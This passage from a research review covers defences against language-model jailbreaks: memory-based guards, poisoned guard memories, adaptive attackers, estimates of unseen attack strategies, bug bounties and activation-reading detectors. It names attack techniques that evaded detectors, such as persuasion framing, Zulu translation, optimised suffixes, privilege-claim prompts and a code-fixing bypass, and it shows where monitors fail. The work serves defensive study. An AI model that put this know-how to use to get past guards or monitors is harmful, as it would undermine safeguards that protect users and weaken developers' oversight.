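| AgentHarm, AutoDAN-Turbo | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% | 62.6 → 72.3 |
| AgentHarm, PAP | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% | 41.0 → 73.2 |

FlipAttack reverses the order of letters or words, which leaves an obvious pattern. PAP uses persuasion, such as an appeal to authority or a plausible reason for the request, and its prompts read like ordinary prose. The frozen memory blocked only 26.1% of PAP attacks on AgentHarm and allowed 94.9% of harmless tasks, for an F1 of 41.0. By the end of the stream, the system blocked 65.5% of the attacks and allowed 83.0% of the harmless tasks, for an F1 of 73.2.

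In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks, this would mean about 39 fewer successful attacks and 12 more false refusals. But F1 gives the two halves of the test equal weight, and attacks are normally a small part of traffic. If 100 requests in 10,000 were harmful, the same change would stop 39 more attacks and refuse about 1,180 more harmless requests. The real number of extra refusals would probably be lower, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are counterparts of its harmful ones and everyday requests are easier to tell apart from attacks. Still, a developer would want to know the FRR on its own users' traffic before accepting this trade.

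The system also had some help in the test. Each harmful prompt came with a ready-made harmless counterpart, which a deployed system would have to write for itself. By the end of an AgentHarm stream, the system had seen as many as 176 examples of the new attack. The automatic reviewer seems to have been less of a problem, since replacing its verdicts with the correct ones changed the final F1 on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points.

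Retraining a guard on the known attacks gave more protection against a new attack than the frozen memory did, but it led to more refusals of harmless requests. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the prompts from five attacks and tested it on the one left out. On HarmBench it let through only 0.9% of attacks on average, but it refused between 17.5% and 20.4% of harmless requests. Its average F1 was 88.9, compared with 84.8 for the frozen memory. Membrane reached 90.9 only after learning from the live attacks, which the retrained guard could not do. On XSTest, guards retrained in this way refused 52.5% of the harmless prompts.

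In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues filled the memory with lessons from a single attack and tested the guard on the others. On HarmBench its average F1 was 80.8, which is 87% of its 92.8 on the attack it had learned from. On AgentHarm it averaged 69.5, which is 88% of 79.0. A guard with no memory scored 60.5 on HarmBench and 71.5 on AgentHarm, so the lessons clearly carried over to other attacks on HarmBench but may not have helped on AgentHarm. A gain of a few points on AgentHarm is still possible, because the no-memory averages include undisguised requests, which are easier. Lessons from other attacks helped least against PAP.

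### Poisoned memories

If a system writes lessons from what users send, an attacker can try to plant false ones. Choi and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the feedback that the system learns from but cannot see inside it. They added false lessons at rates of up to 20%. At the highest rate, lessons meant to make the guard refuse harmless requests raised the FRR from 10.8% to 15.4%, and lessons meant to make it accept harmful ones raised the ASR from 2.1% to 2.5%. The search seldom found the false lessons, and when it did, the Retrieval Critic discarded more than a third of them.

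Choi and colleagues then gave the attacker direct access to the memory. False cells at a rate of 20% raised the FRR to 32.1%, but the ASR never exceeded 2.5%. This attacker could therefore stop many people from getting answers but could not use the cells to get harmful ones. When they gave unvetted cells a tenth of the normal weight in the search, the guard never received the false cells, and the FRR returned to 10.8%. Cells written through the system's normal procedure keep their full weight, so this remedy does not help against an attacker who works through feedback.

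These effects are much smaller than those Huang and colleagues found when they corrupted a guard's retraining data. A false cell can affect only the prompts that retrieve it, while retraining changes the whole guard. However, the attacks differed too much for a fair comparison, and Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions. Such an attacker could write false conditions for permitting requests, which would not be possible if the memory stored only attacks.

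### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can also try to disguise a prompt so that it doesn't match the stored attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests a guard that searches stored jailbreaks and has a second tool for examining the prompt. The researchers repeatedly replaced words with synonyms to make each attack less like the stored ones. More attacks evaded the search, so a guard that relied on it alone would have become less effective. The full guard detected slightly more attacks than before, possibly because the changes damaged the patterns that the attacks relied on or made the attacks easier for the second tool to detect.

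Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested stronger attackers in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Their defence, SED, protects agents by turning past failures into security policies. They compared it with four others: Llama Guard 3, an ordinary guard model; SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a memory but did not learn during the test; DRIFT, which protects agents from instructions hidden in the material they read; and GuardAgent, which uses a language model to check each action. The attackers were AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which conducts jailbreaks over several turns. Both could send the defended agent a limited number of prompts and revise them based on its answers. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

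| Defence | Attacks prepared in advance | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| DRIFT | 16.6% | 79.7% | 50.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| SED | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about two thirds of the prepared attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it barely reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate. SafeHarbor also failed against AutoDAN-Turbo, despite having a memory. Testing either guard with a fixed set of prompts would have made a developer far too confident in it.

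SED adds up to three relevant policies to the agent's instructions, along with any more general policies that cover them. After the agent finishes, a judge reads the full record of its actions. If the result was harmful, SED stores the record and writes policies that describe the warning signs and the right response. It merges overlapping policies and arranges them in a tree, with general policies above specific ones. A general policy can then catch an attack variant that no specific policy describes.

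Each part of this process reduced the ASR. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42.3% of the time against an agent that could consult only records of successful attacks. Its success rate fell to 28.1% when the agent had policies written from those records, and to 17.8% when the policies were arranged in a tree. In Membrane, too, examples helped somewhat and descriptions of the method helped more. GuardAgent used the same underlying model as SED and did far worse, so the model's own judgement can't explain SED's results.

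The advantage was smaller on Kimi K3, which resisted these attacks better to begin with. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded in 19.4% of attempts on it without a defence, 12.2% with SafeHarbor and 10.4% with SED. When an agent rarely fails, a memory-based defence has fewer failures to learn from and less room to improve on other defences.

Le and colleagues also froze SED's memory after the first 100 harmful requests in a stream of X-Teaming attacks on another model, GLM-5.2. Over the whole stream, the attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning. The early lessons therefore provided about 70% of the improvement. They stayed relevant because X-Teaming remained the same program throughout, even though it kept revising its prompts.

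The agent scored lower on AgentHarm's harmless tasks when SED continued to learn during them. It scored 66.9% without a memory, 64.7% with a frozen set of policies learned from attacks, and 63.1% with continued learning. Some legitimate tasks involve steps that look harmful by themselves, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these tasks as failures, and SED then wrote policies that blocked similar ones. A judge that makes this mistake can therefore make the defence more restrictive even when nobody is attacking it.

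SED was weakest before it had seen an attack. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo got past it ten times, including on the earliest requests, when SED's memory was still empty. Le and colleagues expect similar trouble with attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures, because the memory may not contain a suitable policy or the search may miss one that is there.

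## Why rare attacks escape the update cycle

The defences in the last two sections can learn a lot from a few examples. Peng and colleagues found that one jailbreak per strategy was enough to stop most attacks of the same kind. But someone has to find that first example, which is hard when the attack is rare. An attack is rare here if its strategy makes up so small a share of traffic that the defender has seen few or no examples of it.

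If someone posts a new jailbreak on a popular forum, thousands of people may try it the next day, and the developer will soon have plenty of examples. A method that three people have used quietly for a year is harder to find, even though it is older.

### One attack in a million conversations

A simple probability example with illustrative numbers shows where the update cycle fails. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and one in a million uses a particular strategy, so the strategy appears ten times a day. For simplicity, assume it always succeeds.

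If reviewers read 100,000 conversations chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the attack is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a jailbreak strategy is used in one conversation in a million, defenders would have to read about three million randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a strategy used in one conversation in 1,000, about 3,000 would be enough.

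The developer could instead run an automatic monitor on every conversation. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of real attacks (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false positive rate). The table compares a day's flags for a common strategy and a rare one.

| | One attack per 1,000 conversations | One attack per million |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 10 |
| Attacks flagged | 9,000 | 9 |
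| Harmless conversations flagged | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 47% | 0.09%, or one in 1,100 |

The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but reviewers looking for the rare attack have to read about 1,100 flagged conversations to find one. A false positive rate 100 times lower would reduce this to about 12. However, if the developer lowers the rate by raising the monitor's threshold, the monitor will also miss more attacks.

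Now suppose that reviewers have time for about 2,200 of the 10,000 flags each day. They will find two of the nine flagged attacks, so they recognise 20% of the day's ten successes. On average, the attack will succeed five times up to and including the first success they recognise (1 ÷ 0.2). They may be less lucky, since there is an 11% chance that the first ten successes all go unnoticed. If the developer then takes three days to deploy a patch, the attack succeeds another 30 times, for a total of 35. In general,

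expected successes = 1/q + λD,

where q is the share of successes that the developer recognises, λ is the number of successes per day and D is the number of days needed for the patch.

Faster patching helps most with common attacks. Cutting the delay from three days to one would prevent 20 of the 35 successes. If the strategy appeared only once a month, a three-day delay would add 0.1 successes on average, so a faster patch would barely help. The developer would still expect five successes before recognising one, which would take about five months.

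The formula also assumes that each success has the same chance of being noticed, but a monitor that misses a strategy once may miss it every time. An average recognition rate of 20% could mean that the monitor always recognises one strategy and never recognises four equally common ones. The developer would then never learn about those four from the monitor.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

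A developer can estimate how often unseen attack strategies occur, even though it can't list them. The method dates to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, puts each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will be a colour not yet drawn. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

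The Good–Turing estimate, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives it, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. For attacks, this becomes

chance that the next attack uses an unseen strategy ≈ strategies seen once ÷ attacks observed.

If a developer has observed 1,000 attacks and 30 strategies appeared only once, the estimate is 30/1,000, or 3%.

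This works because 30 of the 1,000 attacks use a strategy that appears only once. If one attack is removed at random, there is a 3% chance that its strategy doesn't appear among the other 999. If strategy i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of the estimate after n attacks is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all strategies. The expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is almost the same for a large sample.

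A single estimate may still be inaccurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For n = 1,000 attacks, the typical error is then about 2.5 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 3%.

Software testers already use the method to estimate the risk that remains after testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to find faults in other software. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when testing has found no errors, the estimate is still useful as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. A red team, which attacks a system to test it, could use the same reasoning after a run of failed jailbreaks. If its attempts keep producing new kinds of behaviour, the lack of successes is not very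 reassuring.

The estimate depends on how the developer defines a strategy. If the developer sorted 1,000 attacks into the eight broad categories that Choi and colleagues use, probably none would contain only one attack, and the estimate would be 0%. If it treated every differently worded prompt as a separate strategy, the estimate would be close to 100%. Some strategies may remain undiscovered even when the estimate is zero. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the estimate's error relative to the true value may persist however large the sample grows. Relative error matters for severe harms because a risk of one in 10,000 is very different from one in a million.

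The estimate also gives only the combined share of attacks that use unseen strategies. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) makes this point about research on the missing mass in general. A missing mass of 3% could come from a single strategy, which one update might block, or from 300 strategies that each account for 0.01% of attacks.

### Attackers who choose what the defender has not seen

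The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. This may fairly describe people who copy jailbreaks from the internet without knowing much about the defence. But an attacker who avoids every strategy the defender has seen will use an unseen one 100% of the time, whatever the estimate. The attacker can learn which jailbreaks the guard blocks by trying a few known ones, without needing the developer's records.

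If 5% of attacks come from people who do this and the rest follow the old pattern, the chance that the next attack uses an unseen strategy rises from 3% to about 7.9% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03). The average is still fairly low, but the 5% may include the most determined attackers.

Updates also change the distribution of attacks. When a guard starts blocking a popular jailbreak, the people who used it have a reason to try something else, so the developer's sample reflects how people attacked the old guard. *STADS* investigates a similar bias in fuzzing, which arises when a fuzzer uses the results of earlier tests to choose its next inputs. That problem is milder because the tester owns the fuzzer and can study how it chooses.

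Finally, the developer's 1,000 attacks are a sample of only the attacks its monitor recognised. A strategy the monitor never recognises can't appear in the count even once, so it doesn't raise the estimate. The method can indicate that a developer's records are incomplete, but it can't show that a determined attacker has few options left.

### New and rare attacks in published tests

The system proposed by Hu and Hooi can miss every attack that uses a particular strategy, because it never writes a rule for a prompt it has labelled benign. As an example with invented figures, if the labelling step catches half of the prompts that use a strategy and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers, the system recognises 45% of successful attacks and writes its first rule after an average of 2.2 of them. If the labelling step catches none of the prompts, the system never writes a rule for that strategy.

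The 45% figure also depends on the assumption that the two steps make independent mistakes. Hu and Hooi use the same underlying model for both steps and acknowledge that both inherit its errors of judgement. A disguise that misleads the model in the first step might also mislead it in the second. Choi and colleagues reduce this risk in their live tests of Membrane by using a reviewer from a different model family than the guard.

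Hu and Hooi's tests make successful attacks easier to recognise than they would be in normal use. All 20 prompts in the first batch come from the same attack family. If all 20 succeeded, a system that recognised only 20% of successes would still have a 99% chance of detecting at least one. On the illustrative service above, 20 uses of the rare strategy would be spread over two days and 20 million conversations.

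Choi and colleagues call their live tests "zero-day", a computer security term for a weakness the defender doesn't yet know about. The attack is new to Membrane's memory, but it isn't rare. Each HarmBench stream contains 320 harmful and 320 harmless prompts, and each AgentHarm stream contains 176 of each, so the new attack makes up half the traffic. That is 500,000 times as common as one in a million. The illustrative service would take almost 18 days to receive 176 examples of its rare attack. If it recognised 20% of them, it would take 88 days to recognise 176.

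A defence might not need so many examples. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of examples used to build Membrane's memory, the first seven pairs of harmful and harmless prompts raised its F1 score on HarmBench by about 20 points, and 80 pairs raised it by 32.6. The experiment did not measure how many examples of one unfamiliar attack the system needs. Still, the result fits Peng and colleagues' finding that a guard can learn quickly, and suggests that the main difficulty with rare attacks is finding examples. RapidResponseBench does not test this difficulty, because it gives the defence the same number of recognised jailbreaks for every strategy.

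A realistic test would mix a few attacks into a very large amount of harmless traffic. Membrane takes 12.9 seconds per prompt, so a million prompts would take 149 days if it processed them one at a time. Researchers could instead measure how often a system recognises each attack strategy and how often it wrongly flags harmless conversations, then calculate how well the system would perform at lower attack rates.

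### Looking for rare attacks before they spread

Developers can look for rare attacks without waiting for them to appear in ordinary traffic. They can pay people to find them through bug bounties and red teaming, and watch the places where attackers exchange jailbreaks. The chance of finding an attack then depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are, rather than on the attack's share of traffic. If 100 testers each had an independent 1% chance of finding a weakness, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found it.

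Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 is evidence that this can work. Anthropic and HackerOne invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and two combined several individual jailbreaks.

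In an earlier, invitation-only test by Anthropic, 183 participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions, but none found a universal jailbreak. The public challenge had more participants, which may have helped, but its system also differed from the earlier prototype, which refused many more harmless requests.

In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic also invites researchers to attack classifiers it has not yet deployed. If they find a weakness, the first successful attack happens in a test and does no harm. The company's standing bounty covers deployed systems, and one of its aims, according to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is to test whether monitoring detects the attacks. This could give the company an estimate of q, the share of successful attacks it recognises. If testers succeeded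 50 times and monitoring detected ten of those attacks, q would be 20% for attacks like theirs.

Bounties encourage researchers to look for the attacks they pay for. Anthropic's standing programme focuses on universal jailbreaks, so researchers have less reason to look for narrow ones. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026), although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. The public programme accepts attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in five would not qualify, even though someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

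Other organisations also search for jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Automated searches are cheaper, but *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) notes that a method may concentrate so heavily on one successful attack that it never finds a different one. The researchers therefore measured how many distinct attacks each method found as well as how often it succeeded.

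The Good–Turing estimate could help a developer divide its effort among these sources. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version of it to choose which of several sources to query next for items of interest. If a bounty kept producing strategies that the developer had seen only once, while an automated search kept returning strategies it had already found, the developer should put its next round of funding into the bounty.

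The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested this combination of methods. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after launch, the government restricted access because of the narrow bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic had expected such bypasses. It says in the full statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce and to detect successful ones through monitoring.

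The bypass was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers make such requests constantly, so a monitor would have to pick out the attack from a great many harmless conversations. People looking for weaknesses found it first, which supports the case for outside testing. The long delay before the patch did less harm than it might have because Anthropic had suspended the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported the model's return on July 1. A developer could hardly take a model offline for more than two weeks each time someone reported a narrow jailbreak.

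Anthropic has since expanded its search. According to The Decoder, the company is setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock and has opened a HackerOne programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also keeps customer data from the model for 30 days so that it can look for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack that its monitors missed. If an attack occurs once a month, Anthropic would find one earlier use on average.

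### When one success is too many

The update cycle starts only after an attack succeeds, so at least one attack gets through even if defenders recognise it perfectly and patch it instantly. A bounty helps if a tester is the first to succeed. Suppose well-meaning people have a 90% chance of finding each dangerous strategy first. With 20 such strategies and independent outcomes, there is still an 88% chance that someone malicious finds at least one first. That person has good reason to keep the strategy secret and use it sparingly, which would keep it rare.

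How much this matters depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Anthropic's estimate that an amateur weapon-builder would need dozens of answers is reassuring if its monitors can recognise the attack. If they have a 20% chance of recognising each success, the chance that they miss all of them is about 0.1% for an attacker who needs 30 answers, but 64% for one who needs two. If the monitors cannot recognise the strategy at all, asking for 30 answers is no riskier than asking for two. For harms that require only a few answers, the guard therefore has to block a strategy the first time anyone uses it.

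## How detectors perform on attack types left out of training

A guard can block a new attack type on its first use only if it can recognise that type without having trained on it. To test this, researchers remove every example of one attack type from the training data, train the guard on the rest and count how many attacks of the missing type it catches. They repeat this for each type. Choi and colleagues tested Membrane this way.

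Many tests split the examples at random instead, so the same attack types appear in both training and test.

### Leaving out one type at a time

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, ran both kinds of test on English-language jailbreaks. They combined two collections, with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell them apart. When they split the data randomly into training and test sets, BERT caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks.

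Most of the jailbreaks had no label for their type, so the researchers trained further classifiers to label them. They then withheld from training each of the five types that had enough examples.

| Type left out | What the prompt does | Examples before automatic labelling | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Asks the model to play a part | 112 | 96% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 38 | 100% |
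| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if jailbroken | 34 | 96% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes an administrator mode without restrictions | 22 | 100% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason for breaking the rules | 10 | 92% |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely a guard is to detect it. Superior model, simulated jailbreaking and sudo mode are all ways of claiming extra privileges, so when the researchers removed one from the training data, two closely related strategies remained. Ethical appeal had no closely related strategy, and BERT missed it most often.

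The types also differ in size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Removing role play, the most common type, left BERT with the least training data, and Hawkins and colleagues think this partly explains BERT's result. Ethical appeal was the smallest of the five before automatic labelling, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't explain why it did worst. But a small type also has fewer test prompts, so a few of them can change the detection rate noticeably. A better experiment would use the same amount of training data each time and remove all three privilege types together.

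The withheld types were probably more familiar to the detectors than a real new attack would be. The labelling classifiers made mistakes, so some examples of a withheld type may have stayed in the training data. Words such as "OpenAI", "ethical" and "DAN" (the name of a well-known role-play jailbreak) were also common across the jailbreaks. BERT could use these words to catch a type withheld from its training, though they would not appear in a request written in Morse code.

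### Reading the protected model's activations

Another way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train a detector without any jailbreaks. When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A detector can compare a new prompt's activations with those of ordinary prompts and flag the prompt if they look unusual. This might catch a new disguise that changes the wording of a harmful request but leaves traces of the request inside the model. The method requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic also uses activations in Constitutional Classifiers++, a later version of its guards.

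Zhang and colleagues call their detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). They reason that a jailbreak combines a harmful request with a disguise, so its activations should resemble those of harmful prompts in some layers and harmless prompts in others. MTK follows these changes through the model:

1. The developer assembles a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and records the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer.
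2. When a new prompt arrives, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
3. It finds the ten nearest harmless prompts at each layer and averages their positions in the sorted list.
4. It combines the averages from all the layers into a sequence, called a trajectory, and gives the trajectory an anomaly score.
5. It flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

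Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the average in step 3 as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k,

where k is the number of harmless neighbours (ten in MTK) and mⱼ is the number of harmful prompts that are closer than the jth harmless one. Suppose k is three and the nearest reference prompts, in order, are harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful and harmless. The harmless ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, so their average is 3.33. The formula gives the same result: 2 + (0 + 1 + 3)/3. With k = 10, the lowest possible value is 5.5, which means that the ten nearest prompts are all harmless.

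MTK computes the anomaly score with an isolation forest trained only on the trajectories of harmless prompts. The forest repeatedly splits the trajectories at random values until each one is alone. An unusual trajectory tends to be alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The developer sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate (FPR). For an FPR of 5%, MTK flags any prompt that scores higher than 95% of the harmless ones.

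Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten kinds of jailbreak and four models. They measured how well its scores separated attacks from harmless prompts using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MTK's average AUROC was 0.940, and it had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of jailbreak and model.

MTK also did well against attackers who had full access to the model and the detector. On Llama-2, the strongest attack both worked and escaped MTK at most 19% of the time, compared with 78% for HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a pattern associated with refusals. Attackers could optimise their prompts directly against HiddenDetect, but had to use an approximation of MTK because its rankings change in jumps. A better approximation might make attacks on MTK succeed more often.

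### Goals, framings and images

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the goal of a request from its framing, the way the user presents it. They used GPT-4.1 to write prompts that put the same goal in many framings and many goals in the same framing. For example, a request for advice on preventing piracy can be a plain question or part of a film script. They then trained a small network on pairs of these prompts to turn a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing.

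The detector FrameShield uses only the framing. It learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how framings normally vary, and sets aside the directions that account for 80% of the variation. It scores a new prompt by its squared distance from normal in the remaining directions, with the 95th percentile as the threshold. When FrameShield read the layer that best separated harmful from harmless examples, it classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, classified between 59% and 75% correctly.

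Farzam and colleagues then left some categories of goal, such as fraud or cybersecurity, out of the harmless prompts that define normal framing. The effect varied a great deal, though they describe it as fairly small in most cases. With the best layer, accuracy rose on three of the eight models and fell on five, including from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B. One reason may be that the network only partly separates goal from framing. On Vicuna-13B, the goal explained 19% of the variation in the framing numbers, and the framing explained 23%.

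*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LoD, a detector for models that take images as well as text. LoD trains on safe and unsafe inputs but no attacks. A simple classifier for each layer of the model estimates the probability that the input is unsafe, and LoD keeps the estimates from the layers where the classifier works well. A network called an autoencoder then learns to compress and rebuild these estimates for safe inputs. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately, so a large error suggests an attack.

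Estimates for attacks generally fell between those for safe and plainly unsafe inputs, which suggests that the disguises weakened the signs of harm without removing them. LoD's average AUROC was 0.9999 on each of three models, and it caught about 99.9% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

The four studies withheld different things:

| Test | Attack strategy | Harmful goals | Protected model |
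|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Withheld, apart from labelling errors | Not controlled | Not used by the detector |
| MTK | New, as training included no jailbreaks | Partly from the same collection as the reference bank | Same in training and test |
| FrameShield | Already in the training data | Some categories missing from the harmless reference prompts | Same in training and test |
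| LoD | New, as training included no jailbreaks | From a different collection | Same in training and test |

FrameShield's test therefore provides no evidence about new framings. The attack strategies in MTK's test were new, but its harmful reference prompts and the test requests both came partly from AdvBench, so some requests may have been familiar. LoD's test is stricter because its unsafe training examples came from AdvBench and most of its test requests came from another collection. None of the three detectors that read activations was tested on an unfamiliar model.

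### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of attacks a detector catches against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

A deployed detector uses only one threshold. Suppose a tester has 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. Six harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the other 94 score lower than every attack, so the AUROC is 0.94. But if the developer can accept only five false alarms, the threshold has to be above the sixth-highest harmless score, where the detector catches no attacks. With six false alarms, it could catch all 100. In general, a detector that catches no attacks at an FPR of 5% can still have an AUROC of up to 0.95.

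The low-FPR part of the curve matters most because nearly all traffic is harmless. On the illustrative service with ten million conversations a day, an FPR of 5% would mean about 500,000 false alarms daily.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK and three other detectors that read a model's internals on 12 sets of published jailbreaks. Although the attackers did not try to evade the detectors, one result closely resembles the example above. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for an attack called SAA, but it caught only 11.4% of the prompts at an FPR of 5.4%, compared with all of them at an FPR of 7.6%.

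### Changing the harmless prompts

The developer sets a detector's threshold using a sample of harmless prompts, and the FPR may change when real users write differently. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for an FPR of 5% on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection, depending on the protected model.

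Dolly prompts are also in MTK's reference bank, which probably makes other Dolly prompts look especially normal. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe does not use Dolly for reference and its FPR also exceeded 5% on all four models. GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how a model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. On WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT queries that Peng and colleagues used, thresholds from Dolly led to too many false alarms in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

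When Tehabsim and colleagues used ToxicChat to set the threshold, MTK's FPR returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues' detection rate of 95% at an FPR of 5% may also depend on the choice of ordinary prompts, which came from Dolly in that test. For a version of the same attack on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found a detection rate of 92.9% with the Dolly threshold and 42.9% with the ToxicChat one, although this test had only 42 prompts.

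LoD was also sensitive to the choice of harmless inputs. When Liang and colleagues replaced their safe test questions with questions from MM-Vet2, which require a model to combine several skills, the average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982. LoD would probably flag many of these harmless questions, even though the drop in AUROC looks small. For the model LLaVA, the average error on these questions was 0.107, above the threshold of 0.075 that Liang and colleagues had set.

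### Results for each attack family

The table gives MTK's results for five of the 12 attack sets, using the threshold from ToxicChat. SAA adds an optimised string of characters, called a suffix, to the request. The Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and DrAttack breaks the request into parts. PAIR, as in RapidResponseBench, has another model rewrite the request. Each cell shows the AUROC followed by the share of attacks detected.

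| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
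| Average of all 12 sets | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

Every AUROC in the table is at least 0.85, yet the detection rates range from almost zero to 100%. Which attacks a detector misses also depends on the protected model. MTK detects AutoDAN well on Llama-2 but poorly on Mistral, so a developer can't assume that results from one model apply to another.

The other detectors also missed most prompts in some attack families. In 11 of 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a detection rate below 20% despite an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. Without SAA, this was still true of nine combinations. Eight of those nine, spanning several quite different detectors, missed most prompts that had simply been translated into Zulu.

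The published SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so testing MTK on 500 of them showed only how it handled that request. To test whether the result held for other requests, Tehabsim and colleagues built SAA-850, which puts 850 different requests in the SAA template, each with a published suffix. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3, 1.8% on Vicuna and 99.9% on Mistral, rates similar to those for the published prompts.

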